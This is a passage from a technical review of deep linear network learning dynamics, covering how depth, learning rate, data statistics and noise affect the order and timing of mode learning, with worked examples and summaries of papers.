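$$t=\frac{\tau}{2}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{u_0}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{u_f}}+\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{u_f}-\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{u_0}\right].$$

With $u_0=0.001$ and $u_f=0.5$ this comes to $15.5\,\tau$. The formula gives the time to reach a chosen strength, but it has no simple inverse like the sigmoid for $D=2$. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) also gives its solution for deep networks in this implicit form.

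### A longer wait and a steeper rise

While $u$ is small, $s-u$ is close to $s$. For $D$ above 2 the equation then has the solution

$$u^{-(1-2/D)}=u_0^{-(1-2/D)}-(D-2)\,\frac{s\,t}{\tau}.$$

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

$$t\approx\frac{\tau\,u_0^{-(1-2/D)}}{(D-2)\,s},$$

which is roughly when the plateau ends. (Taken literally, the approximation makes the mode infinitely strong at that moment. In the full equation the factor $s-u$ prevents this.) For $D=4$, $s=1$ and $u_0=0.001$ the estimate is $15.8\,\tau$, close to the exact half-learning time of $15.5\,\tau$.

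With one hidden layer, a small mode doubles at regular intervals. With more layers, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the rise at the end is more abrupt. In the example with $D=4$, the first doubling, from 0.001 to 0.002, takes $4.6\,\tau$, nearly a third of the half-learning time. We again define the transition time as the time a mode would need to go from 0 to $s$ at its top speed. With $s=1$ and $u_0=0.001$, the transition time is 58% of the half-learning time for $D=2$, 9% for $D=4$ and 2% for $D=10$.

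The starting strength also matters much more than it did with one hidden layer. Making $u_0$ a thousand times smaller adds $3.5\,\tau$ to the half-learning time for $D=2$, but multiplies that time by about 32 for $D=4$.

The dependence of learning time on correlation strength, by contrast, follows its simple rule more closely. For the earlier pair of modes with $s=2$ and $s=0.5$, adding a third matrix raises the ratio of half-learning times from 3.3 to 3.8, closer to the ideal 4. For $D=3$ and $u_0=10^{-6}$, the ratio is 3.98.

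Depth therefore also makes it easier to see modes appear one at a time. If the second mode is 90% as strong as the first, the approximations for small $u$ imply that $u_0$ must be no larger than roughly $10^{-10}$ for $D=2$, $10^{-4}$ for $D=3$ and $10^{-3}$ for $D=4$ for the second mode to be only about 10% learned when the first takes off. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) proved a similar difference between two-matrix networks and deeper ones. With two matrices, the starting weights must shrink exponentially as the strengths of two modes approach each other, which makes one-by-one learning possible but hard to observe. The requirement is milder for deeper networks. In the experiments of *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020), deeper networks also came close to the true solution from larger starting weights than two-matrix networks needed,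 but took much longer to get there.

### Does depth slow learning?

The effect of depth on learning time depends on what the comparison holds fixed. We can start every layer at the same strength, say 0.1, whatever the depth, or we can fix the initial strength of the whole product, say at 0.001, and choose the layer strengths to match. The table gives half-learning times for both options with $s=1$, in units of $\tau$, calculated from the equation rather than measured in an experiment.

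| $D$ | Every layer starts at 0.1 | The product starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 50 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 330 | 21 |
| 10 | 12.5 million | 31.5 |
| 20 | $6\times10^{16}$ | 28 |
| 100 | $10^{96}$ | 8.9 |

In the first column, each extra layer multiplies the starting product by 0.1. The plateau lasts about $\tau a_0^{-(D-2)}/\big((D-2)s\big)$, where $a_0$ is the layer strength. This time grows nearly tenfold with each layer, so in practice a network with ten such layers never learns.

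The second column rises to a peak just below $32\,\tau$ around $D=11$ and then falls. It falls because, in the plateau formula with the product fixed, $u_0^{-(1-2/D)}$ can never exceed $1/u_0$ (here 1,000), while the denominator $D-2$ grows without limit. Reducing $u_0$ moves the peak to greater depth, but slowly. For $u_0=10^{-6}$, the peak is near $D=25$.

However, fixing the product is a strong requirement. A product of 0.001 needs layers of strength 0.18 for $D=4$, 0.50 for $D=10$ and 0.93 for $D=100$, so the layers of very deep networks in this column barely weaken the signal. A later section discusses how to choose starting weights that give such layers without knowing the data.

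### Infinite depth and the usable learning rate

As $D$ grows, the exponent $2-2/D$ approaches 2 and the equation approaches $\tau\,du/dt=D\,u^2(s-u)$. Its solution is

$$t=\frac{\tau}{D}\left[\frac{1}{s^2}\ln\frac{u_f(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u_f)}+\frac{1}{s\,u_0}-\frac{1}{s\,u_f}\right].$$

Only the factor in front depends on $D$, so at a fixed learning rate the learning time goes to zero as depth goes to infinity. Saxe and colleagues point out that this conclusion assumes infinitely small steps. Real training takes finite steps, and the largest step that works shrinks with depth.

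To see by how much, consider a mode that has almost reached its target. The equation says that the gap $s-u$ then shrinks at the rate $D\,s^{2-2/D}/\tau$. In discrete training, each step multiplies the gap by $1-\eta D s^{2-2/D}$, and this number must stay above $-1$. Training is therefore stable only for

$$\eta<\frac{2}{D\,s^{2-2/D}} ,$$

which for large $D$ is about $2/(Ds^2)$. For $D=1$ it gives the limit of 2 found earlier for a single weight. The quantity $D\,s^{2-2/D}$ is the largest curvature of the error surface at the balanced solution, often called its sharpness. When there are several modes, the strongest one sets the limit for all.

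Two later papers strengthen this argument. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) proved that the sharpness at the balanced solution is $D\,s^{2-2/D}$, where $s$ is the strength of the strongest mode, and that no other exact solution is flatter. At learning rates slightly above the limit, the mode strength ends up oscillating between two values, and at higher rates it becomes chaotic. In *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, Marion and Chizat (2024) studied networks with one output and inputs that need not be whitened. They showed that the sharpness of every best-fitting network grows at least in proportion to depth, so unbalancing the weights cannot avoid the limit. In their experiments with networks of different depths, training succeeded at learning rates below the threshold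 predicted for each depth and failed above it. The argument depends on the squared error. For classification with a logistic loss and separable classes, Marion and Chizat cite a proof that gradient descent converges at any learning rate.

Now let the learning rate shrink with depth as the limit requires, so that $\eta=c/(D\,s^{2-2/D})$ for some fixed number $c$ below 2. The factor $D$ cancels, and the number of steps approaches

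$$\frac1c\left[\ln\frac{u_f(s-u_0)}{u_0(s-u_f)}+\frac{s}{u_0}-\frac{s}{u_f}\right].$$

The logarithmic term alone is the time for one hidden layer. The rest of the expression is the extra delay of an infinitely deep network, which is finite and about $s/(c\,u_0)$ steps. The next table gives half-learning times in steps for $s=1$ and $c=0.1$, again computed from the equation.

| $D$ | Steps, $u_0=0.001$ | Steps, $u_0=0.1$ |
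|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 69 | 22 |
| 3 | 270 | 36 |
| 4 | 620 | 46 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 74 |
| 100 | 8,900 | 99 |
| no limit | 10,000 | 102 |

The delay, though finite, can be long. When a mode's strength starts at 0.001, an infinitely deep network needs about 145 times as many steps as a network with one hidden layer. When it starts at 0.1, the infinitely deep network needs less than five times as many. Saxe and colleagues conclude that fast training of deep networks depends on finding starting weights that give every mode a large strength.

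The delay is longer for weak modes because the strongest mode determines the learning rate. If the strongest mode has strength $s_{\max}$, the delay for a mode of strength $s$ is about $s_{\max}^2/(c\,s\,u_0)$ steps. Saxe gives the same dependence in his lecture slides, where the delay is inversely proportional to the weakest mode's strength times the starting product.

When the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/D$, depth can either slow or speed up learning, so the slowing in the table is not a general rule. The equation allows both because $u^{2-2/D}$ decreases with depth when $u$ is below 1 and increases when $u$ is above 1. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* proves, for general matrices, that training curves converge to a limit as depth increases with $\eta D$ fixed. In its simulation of recovering a $20\times20$ matrix from some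 of its entries, deeper networks converged faster.

The rate $D\,s^{2-2/D}/\tau$ also determines how fast a learned mode responds to a small change. At the same learning rate and with $s=1$, a network with four matrices responds four times as fast as a shallow one. If each network uses its own scaled learning rate, all depths respond equally fast, in about $1/c$ steps. Depth thus slows learning from a small start but does not slow later adjustments. With $D=10$, $c=0.1$ and $u_0=0.001$, a mode takes about 3,200 steps to reach half strength and about 10 to follow a small change.

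### The test on MNIST

Saxe and colleagues tested the prediction of a finite delay on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained networks of fifteen depths, from 3 to 100 layers of units ($D=2$ to $D=99$), on 50,000 images. Every hidden layer had 1,000 units. The networks took the 784 pixel values of an image as input and were trained to output a 1 for the correct digit and a 0 for the other nine. Every network started aligned, with mode strength 0.001, so the experiment corresponds to the comparison with a fixed product.

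For each depth they tried twenty learning rates between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and kept the one that gave the shortest learning time. The learning time was the number of iterations until the training error fell below a fixed threshold, chosen to represent nearly complete learning. Learning times levelled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the depth. Both results agree with the theory, though neighbouring learning rates on the grid differ by a factor of about 1.4, which limits the precision of the learning rate result.

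The experiment measures learning time in iterations, which doesn't account for the computation each one needs. The shallowest of these networks has about 0.8 million weights and the deepest about 98 million, so even if both needed the same number of iterations, the deepest would need on the order of a hundred times as much computation. The extra layers give a linear network no more expressive power, and according to the paper, these networks perform far worse on the digits than nonlinear ones. The experiment shows that depth need not make training impossibly slow, but it gives no reason to prefer a deep linear network in practice.

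### Counting only the layers that start small

When every layer starts at 0.1, learning time grows exponentially with depth, but the number of layers alone does not cause this growth. In a chain of four weights with target 1, half-learning takes $50\,\tau$ if all four start at 0.1, but $1.9\,\tau$ if two start at 0.1 and the other two at 1. That is less time than a chain of two weights takes when both start at 0.1.

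*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) turned this observation into a theorem that also covers networks with smooth nonlinear functions such as tanh. If the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at ordinary size, the time to leave the first plateau is independent of $\varepsilon$ for $r=1$, proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$, and proportional to $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\geq3$. These are the deep linear formulas with the depth $D$ replaced by $r$. Total depth and width affect only the constant factor.

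The proof works because all the hidden activity stays near zero during the plateau, and a smooth function is almost a straight line near zero. A linear network exactly conserves the differences between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers, so these differences are approximately conserved during the plateau. Rawal and DeWeese trained networks with $r$ from 1 to 6. For each $r$, they used one starting scale to fix the constant, then predicted the escape times at the other scales. The predictions agreed closely with the simulations.

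The theorem requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs, since otherwise a network near zero has no signal to learn from. It also covers only the first escape from the plateau. With a single output, several nonlinear features of the target leave the plateau together, along one direction, whereas the separate modes of a deep linear network leave one after another.

### Very wide networks and power laws

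The aligned start also leaves out the randomness of ordinary starting weights. In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) instead used large random weights and random data, and derived equations for the average course of training when width, input size and number of examples are all large. The random weights act partly as noise that slows training and fades as the network gets wider. If the weights and updates are scaled so that the change in the hidden layers stays constant as width grows, wider networks learn faster and the best learning rate hardly changes. Under another common scaling, wide networks approach a model that is linear in its weights, and the best learning rate rises with width.

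Their results for depth concern residual networks, in which each layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it. When the additions had a fixed size, the best learning rate changed by several orders of magnitude as the network got deeper. When they divided the additions by the square root of the depth, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant, and the training curves approached a limit. The stability argument suggests that the rate stays nearly constant because sharpness sums the squared influence of every layer, so $D$ layers with influence proportional to $1/\sqrt D$ contribute the same total at any depth. The $1/D$ rule for the learning rate therefore applies to plain stacks of matrices but not to these residual networks.

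Bordelon and Pehlevan also considered data with very many modes, where the inputs vary less along each successive mode. On such data the error often falls as a power of time, $t^{-p}$ for a shallow network. If the variance of the $i$-th input direction falls as $i^{-a}$ and the target's weight on it falls as $i^{-b}$, then $p=(a+2b-1)/a$. For example, with $a=2$ and $b=0$, the target depends equally on every direction, and $p=0.5$. Tasks with $p<1$ count as hard, because much of the target lies along directions in which the inputs barely vary. For hard tasks, adding a hidden layer raises the exponent from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$, but Bordelon and Pehlevan found that more layers do not raise it further.

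Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, reached a different answer in October 2026. They argue that the earlier analysis applied to all depths a relation that holds only for two matrices, though they add that the two settings are not directly comparable. In their theorem the exponent for hard tasks is

$$\frac{pD}{1+p(D-1)} ,$$

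which agrees with the earlier formula at $D=2$ and keeps rising. For $p=0.5$ it is 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8 for $D=1$ to 4, and it approaches 1. Halving the error then takes 4 times as long as before in a shallow network, but only 2.4 times as long with four matrices. For easy tasks, with $p>1$, the exponent is $p$ at every depth.

The difference comes from the size of the learned map. In a hard task, the target has so much weight in the weakly varying directions that the map keeps growing as the network learns them. As the map grows, so do the weights in each layer, and larger weights produce larger gradients, just as a larger $u$ speeds up a single mode. This effect increases with depth. In an easy task, the map soon stops growing, so learning gets no further speedup.

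Two qualifications limit what this means for training. The theorem for small starting weights counts time from the end of the plateau, and the plateau still grows as a power of the starting scale for $D\geq3$. The theorem also assumes gradient flow, where larger gradients cannot cause instability. In discrete training, they bring the network closer to the stability limit. If each network used the largest constant learning rate that remained stable to the end, the effective step of a deep network could not exceed that of a shallow one, and the advantage in the exponent should disappear. The theorem establishes a gain when the networks share the same small learning rate, which is a different comparison from the one Saxe and colleagues made on MNIST.

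Watanabe and colleagues estimated $p$ at 0.48 for a regression task built from CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images. Deeper linear networks did reduce the error faster on this task. The pattern was weaker in networks with ReLU units, which set negative numbers to zero. Deeper ReLU networks had lower error late in training on a task with $p=0.6$, but no consistent advantage on one with $p=1.4$. The predicted exponents were harder to observe in deeper networks, because the power law needs more input dimensions to emerge as depth increases.

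### Accuracy that falls before it recovers

All the times so far refer to mode strengths or to the error. Classifiers are often judged by their accuracy, the share of examples for which the correct class gets the highest output, and accuracy can change very differently from the error during training. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) trained networks from very small random weights and found that accuracy often rose early, while the error was still on its plateau, then dropped sharply and recovered only much later. Accuracy was lowest at about the time the error began to fall.

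In a comparison of linear networks trained on MNIST, accuracy rose steadily with one weight matrix but dipped markedly during training with two or three, although all three networks can represent the same linear maps. The data never changed, so a drop in accuracy is not by itself evidence of interference from new data.

For a shallow network and whitened inputs, the steady rise occurs because gradient flow moves the map in a straight line from its starting point to the best linear map. Once the network classifies an example the same way as the best map, it continues to do so. If the best map classifies every example correctly, accuracy can never fall.

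With two matrices, the map passes through two stages while it is still too small to affect the error. At first the modes grow in proportion to their correlation strengths, so the map is a tiny copy of the target and classifies examples as well as the target does. Mode $\alpha$ then grows as $\sinh(2s_\alpha t/\tau)$, which increases the ratio of strong modes to weak ones. For two modes with strengths 2 and 1, the ratio starts at 2 to 1 and reaches 55 to 1 by $t=2\tau$. The strongest mode then determines nearly every classification, and examples that depend on weaker modes are misclassified until those modes catch up.

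Gusev and colleagues proved that the drop can be total. In their example, each of many inputs has a randomly chosen output as its correct class, so some outputs are correct for more inputs than others and have stronger modes. In the limit of tiny starting weights and large networks, accuracy rises to 100%, falls to 0 and returns to 100%, provided the hidden layer is wide enough. If every input has its own output, all modes are equally strong and a network with two matrices shows no drop. Simulations with three matrices show a drop even in this case, which the theory does not yet explain.

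When one mode is strictly the strongest, the theorem covers the early rise and the drop for three or more matrices, though for more than three it guarantees them only with probability at least one half. Nobody has proved recovery from an ordinary random start at these depths. To show how it can happen, Gusev and colleagues use the aligned, balanced start again, with the equation $\tau\,du/dt=D\,u^{2-2/D}(s-u)$. In that case, the strongest mode slows down as it approaches its target, the weaker modes complete their own plateaus, and the network permanently regains the accuracy of the full map.

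## Category structure, correlated inputs and noise: how data statistics set the order of learning

The order in which a network learns different modes depends mainly on their correlation strengths, which come from the data, while depth affects the spacing between their learning times. A feature that many items share contributes to a strong mode, so a network that starts from small weights learns what its training items have in common before it learns what distinguishes them.

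### Four items and seven features

Add an oak and a rose to the canary and the salmon of the earlier example, and give each of the four items its own input unit. All four grow. The animals move and the plants have roots. The canary also flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The entries of $\Sigma_{yx}$ are then:

| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
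| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the transpose of this matrix by the matrix itself gives

$$\Sigma_{yx}^\top\Sigma_{yx}=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{pmatrix},$$

which counts shared features. Each item has three, two animals or two plants share two, and an animal and a plant share one. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the input patterns of the modes, and the square roots of its eigenvalues are the correlation strengths. The pattern $(1,1,1,1)$ has eigenvalue $3+2+1+1=7$, and $(1,1,-1,-1)$ has $3+2-1-1=3$. The patterns $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$ both have $3-2=1$. With $\tau=1000$ steps and $u_0=0.001$, the formula for one hidden layer gives these half-learning times:

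| Mode | $s$ | Half-learning time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| all four items | $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ | 1,490 |
| animals rather than plants | $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ | 2,150 |
| canary rather than salmon | 1 | 3,450 |
| oak rather than rose | 1 | 3,450 |

A network that has learned only the first mode gives every item the same output, which is the average over the four items: 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving, 0.5 for having roots, and 0.25 for each of the four remaining features. For the animals, the second mode raises moving to 1 and lowers having roots to 0, but the network still gives the canary and the salmon identical outputs until it learns the third mode.

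In a 2019 paper on semantic development, Saxe and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden units and small random starting weights on this data set (up to a constant factor). The mode strengths followed the predicted curves. The hidden activity separated animals from plants first and one animal from another only later, an order they call progressive differentiation.

The order doesn't depend on this table of features. In the *Supplementary Information* to that paper, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli analysed features that pass down a branching tree and occasionally change on the way, as in their 2013 simulations. They proved that the modes for broad branches are always stronger than those for finer ones. If each branch splits many times, the time to learn a level of the tree is proportional to $\sqrt{M/\Delta}$, where $M$ is the number of branches at that level and $\Delta$ is the extra similarity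 between items that share one of those branches. If $\Delta$ is the same at every level and each branch has four sub-branches, each level takes about twice as long to learn as the one above it.

### Predictions that get worse before they get better

Each output is a sum over modes, and the modes can push it in opposite directions. When the input is the salmon, the first two modes each raise the output "flies" by up to 0.25, and the third lowers it by up to 0.5. The solution gives these outputs for the salmon:

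| Steps | grows | moves | has roots | swims | flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2,600 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 3,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The network's prediction that a salmon can fly peaks at about 0.38 and then disappears, although the training data never contain a flying salmon. With much smaller starting weights, the peak would approach 0.5, because the second mode would be fully learned before the third became noticeable. The total error falls throughout training. Gradient descent reduces the error summed over all items and features, and the fastest way to do that sometimes increases the error on a single item-feature pair.

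Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to false beliefs in children, such as the belief that worms have bones, which no child could have learned from direct experience. A theory in which children accumulate facts one by one does not predict such errors. A shallow network trained on the same inputs doesn't make them either. All its modes grow at the same pace, so if its weights start at zero, the three contributions to "flies" always cancel and the output for the salmon stays at zero.

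The length of such an episode depends on how much the two modes differ. If their strengths are $s$ and $s-\Delta$, with $\Delta$ small, the second mode reaches half strength later than the first by about

$$\frac{\tau\Delta}{2s^2}\ln\frac{s}{u_0},$$

which is half the interval that Saxe and colleagues derive for nearly complete learning. Features of similar importance therefore produce only short-lived errors.

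### How far the comparison with children goes

The hidden layer also determines how the network generalizes. Suppose it learns the new fact that a canary is warm-blooded, and to protect its other knowledge it changes only the weights from the hidden units to a new output unit. Its prediction for another item $j$ is then

$$\frac{h_j\cdot h_{\text{canary}}}{\|h_{\text{canary}}\|^2},$$

where $h_j$ is the hidden activity for that item. With only the first mode in place, all items produce the same hidden activity, so the network predicts 1 for the salmon, the oak and the rose. Once it has also learned the second mode, the prediction is still 1 for the salmon but only 0.21 for the plants. At the end of training it is 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the plants. Children also generalize new facts more narrowly as they get older.

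These are resemblances in order and shape. The data sets in the 2019 paper are artificial, and its solutions do not fit the ages at which children learn anything. The paper's strongest support for extending its results to nonlinear networks is a visual comparison, which shows hidden activity in the exact solution separating in the same sequence as in a nonlinear network that Rogers and McClelland simulated in 2004.

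The evidence that fits this theory least well concerns categories of intermediate breadth. People name a robin as a bird more quickly than as an animal or as a robin, and in laboratory experiments they often learn intermediate categories first, even when all items appear equally often. A network trained on the kind of tree described above always learns the broadest category first. Saxe and colleagues reply that the naming results come from older children and adults, whereas the broad-to-fine order comes from infants who cannot yet speak. They also constructed data in which intermediate categories have the strongest modes. This happens when categories at that level have negative similarity, meaning that one tends to have the features that the other lacks.

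This reply makes the theory more flexible but harder to test. The theory can accommodate either order, so its prediction for children depends on the statistics of what they experience. It also assumes that perceptual similarity plays almost no part, since whitened inputs make a canary as different from a robin as from an oak. Saxe and colleagues suggest that earlier processing in the brain may separate similar inputs in this way. They acknowledge that a linear model leaves out context-dependent reasoning and much else in human knowledge.

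### Inputs that vary by different amounts

Real inputs are rarely whitened. The exact solution survives if every input pattern $v_\alpha$ is also an eigenvector of $\Sigma_{xx}$, with the input variance $\lambda_\alpha$ as its eigenvalue. The modes then stay separate, and with balanced weights a mode in a network with one hidden layer follows

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u\,(s-\lambda u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s/\lambda}{1-\left(1-\frac{s}{\lambda u_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}} .$$

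With a hidden layer, the final strength is $s/\lambda$, and the half-learning time is $\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{\lambda u_0}-1\right)$. The input variance $\lambda$ affects this time only through the logarithm. A shallow network follows $\tau\,du/dt=s-\lambda u$, so the gap to the final strength shrinks at the rate $\lambda/\tau$. The correlation strength $s$ has no effect on that rate. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, derived the hidden-layer solution and proved similar bounds for finite step sizes.

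The two kinds of network can therefore learn the same modes in opposite orders. Let inputs vary strongly along mode A, which predicts little about the output, and weakly along mode B, which predicts more. With $\tau=1000$ and $u_0=0.001$, the formulas give:

| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| input variance $\lambda$ | 4 | 1 |
| correlation strength $s$ | 1 | 2 |
| final strength $s/\lambda$ | 0.25 | 2 |
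| half-learning time, shallow | 170 | 690 |
| half-learning time, one hidden layer | 2,760 | 1,900 |

The shallow network learns A first and the deep one learns B first. The same difference appears when a learned mode has to follow a small change in its target. The response time is $\tau/\lambda$ in the shallow network and $\tau/2s$ in the deep one, so A responds faster in the shallow network (250 steps against 1,000) and B in the deep one (250 against 500).

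In their supplement, Saxe and colleagues print a version of the deep network's formula with $\tau/2s\lambda$ in place of $\tau/2s$, but the extra $\lambda$ doesn't follow from the supplement's own equations for the weight matrices. The error greatly affects one of the supplement's examples, in which a network receives the two side lengths of a rectangle and has to report their difference, scaled to unit variance. If each length has variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the relevant mode has $\lambda=1-\rho$ and $s=\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.99 increases the deep network's half-learning time 13-fold, from 3,450 to about 46,000 steps, whereas the supplement's scaling implies a thousandfold increase. A shallow network slows down a hundredfold, from 690 to 69,000 steps. The supplement is still right that correlation between the two lengths makes their difference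 harder to learn.

The network learns the modes with the strongest correlations first, but these are not always the modes that reduce the error most. A learned mode removes $s^2/(2\lambda)$ from the error. If one mode has $s=2$ and $\lambda=8$, and another has $s=\lambda=1$, the network learns the first one earlier, although it removes only 0.25 from the error and the second removes 0.5. If there is a single hidden unit, the second mode later displaces the first, so the network loses something it had learned although the data have not changed. Gidel and colleagues describe the successive stages as the best possible maps of rank 1, 2 and so on, which requires that ranking the modes by $s$ and by $s^2/\lambda$ gives the same order.

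### Which data satisfy the matching condition

A network that learns to reproduce its own input always satisfies the condition. It has $s=\lambda$, and its half-learning times are exactly inversely proportional to the input variance. More generally, *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) showed that the solution applies if the matrix of similarities between the inputs commutes with the matrix of similarities between the outputs, which means that the two matrices share a set of eigenvectors.

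Varying how often items appear is a simple way to test this condition. If each item has its own input unit and appears $n$ times in the training set, the input variance for that unit is $n$. If the item's output pattern is also orthogonal to all the others, $s$ is proportional to $n$. The final strength then doesn't depend on $n$, and the learning time is inversely proportional to $n$ in both shallow and deep networks. Language models show an altered form of this dependence. In the four-item example, however, the outputs overlap, so if the canary appears more often than the salmon, the two similarity matrices no longer commute and the exact solution no longer applies.

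Rubruck and colleagues used the condition to study bias terms, the adjustable constants that most networks add to their units. A bias on the hidden layer works like an extra input that always equals 1. Adding this input to the four items raises the shared mode's input variance from 1 to 5 and its correlation strength from $\sqrt7$ to $\sqrt{35}\approx5.9$. The other modes are unchanged. The half-learning time of the shared mode drops from 1,490 to about 600 steps, so the network gives the average answer, whatever the input, for longer. Rubruck and colleagues proved that, under a symmetry condition on the data, a linear network with such a bias learns this answer first.

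The same early phase appeared in convolutional networks, which are nonlinear, when the inputs were handwritten digits and each digit belonged to a hierarchy of categories. It also appeared without bias terms if the inputs were correlated, because most inputs then contain some of the average input. People who trained on a hierarchical task for three days showed a similar tendency in how often they correctly rejected labels that did not apply. This supports the idea that people also rely on average answers early in learning, though the mechanism may be different.

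### When the directions do not match

If the input patterns are not eigenvectors of $\Sigma_{xx}$, the modes mix during training. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) cites an earlier argument that a general formula for the weights probably can't be derived. It instead solves most of the problem for a special case with one output, where the inputs vary more along one direction $\mu$ than along any other. The correct map is $y=\beta\cdot x$, with $\beta$ at some angle to $\mu$.

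While the weights are small, they grow along the input-output correlation $\Sigma_{xx}\beta$, as Martin and colleagues expected for inputs that are not whitened. Multiplying by $\Sigma_{xx}$ turns $\beta$ towards $\mu$. In one simulation, with 30 inputs, 50 hidden units and 10,000 training examples, the variance was 21 along $\mu$ and 1 along every other direction, and $\beta$ was at an angle of 73 degrees to $\mu$. The direction of early growth was 9 degrees from $\mu$ and 64 degrees from $\beta$.

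Training then had two phases. After a plateau, the network rapidly learned the best map along its initial direction. That map removes 71% of the error, according to a calculation from the same parameters. The weights then turned sharply towards $\beta$ while the rest of the error declined smoothly. Watanabe and colleagues reduced these dynamics to two coupled equations, whose solution closely matched the simulation. In these equations, the weights grow at the rate $6.4/\tau$ in the first phase, but the remaining gap shrinks at only about $0.3/\tau$ at the start of the turn.

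If $\beta$ is parallel or perpendicular to $\mu$, the directions match and the network doesn't have to turn. A shallow network that starts at zero also learns the component along $\mu$ first, because the input variance is greatest in that direction. Depth therefore doesn't cause the turn, although it does cause the plateau before it.

Gidel and colleagues measured how far the directions are from matching in real classification data. As a fraction of the size of $\Sigma_{xx}$, the mismatch was 0.028 for the MNIST digits, 0.030 for the CIFAR-10 images and 0.17 for a version of ImageNet with small pictures. A similar measure of how far the inputs were from being whitened was about 0.7 for all three, so matching is the more realistic assumption. However, their bound on the resulting error in the weights grows as $e^{ct^2}$ with training time $t$, so a small mismatch guarantees accuracy only early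 in training. The measure also gives most weight to directions with large variance, so it can be small even if the directions match poorly where the variance is low, and a task may depend on those directions.

### Signal before noise

A finite set of noisy examples contains chance correlations. These form modes of their own, which a network also learns if it trains for long enough. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, used the learning curves for networks with one hidden layer and results on large random matrices to calculate when this happens.

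In the teacher-student set-up, one linear network, the teacher, generates training outputs with added noise, and a second network, the student, learns from them. In an example with 100 orthogonal inputs and 50 outputs, the teacher has a single mode of strength 3, and the noise in each output has a standard deviation of 0.1. This noise is more than twice the typical size of the signal in a single output. Noise alone would give modes with strengths between 0.29 and 1.71. The noise raises the strength of the teacher's mode in the data to 3.25, but the mode's input and output patterns stay close to the true ones.

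With $\tau=1000$ and $u_0=0.001$, the student half-learns the teacher's mode after about 1,240 steps, the strongest noise mode after 2,180 and the weakest after 9,700. Its error on new, noise-free examples, divided by the error of a student that always outputs zero, falls to about 0.17 near step 1,500. If training continues to the end, the student reproduces all the noise and this ratio rises to 5.6. Stopping early works because the signal is strong enough to be learned before the noise.

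A shallow student benefits far less from early stopping. With whitened inputs, it learns signal and noise at the same rate, so stopping early only shrinks the whole map, and its error never falls below 0.85.

The method fails for weak signals. With these dimensions, a teacher's mode with a strength below 0.84 is undetectable in the strongest patterns of the data, and no stopping time can recover it. The 2019 semantic theory applies the same threshold to categories. Suppose a category's characteristic features each occur with probability 0.4 in its members and 0.1 in other items. In an environment of 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features is then at 1.26 times the threshold, so a network can begin to detect it.

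Lampinen and Ganguli confirmed their predictions in simulations. Students with random starting weights learned slightly later than aligned ones, especially with three hidden layers, but reached almost the same minimum error. Nonlinear students went through similar stages but began to overfit earlier. Lampinen and Ganguli suspect that noise can attach to a strong mode that a nonlinear network has already learned, whereas in a linear network the modes are orthogonal, which prevents this.

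The theory also explains why networks learn random labels more slowly than real ones. Randomizing the outputs preserves their total variance but spreads it over all the modes. In the example, this lowers the strongest mode's strength from 3.25 to 1.85 and raises its half-learning time from 1,240 to about 2,030 steps.

Lampinen and Ganguli found that when a network learns two tasks at the same time, whether one helps or harms the other depends on the strengths of the two signals and on how well the tasks' input patterns align, but not on their output patterns. A strong task can raise the signal of a related weak task above the noise threshold, but a poorly aligned task makes the network worse at a moderately strong one.

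### How concepts become directions in the hidden layer

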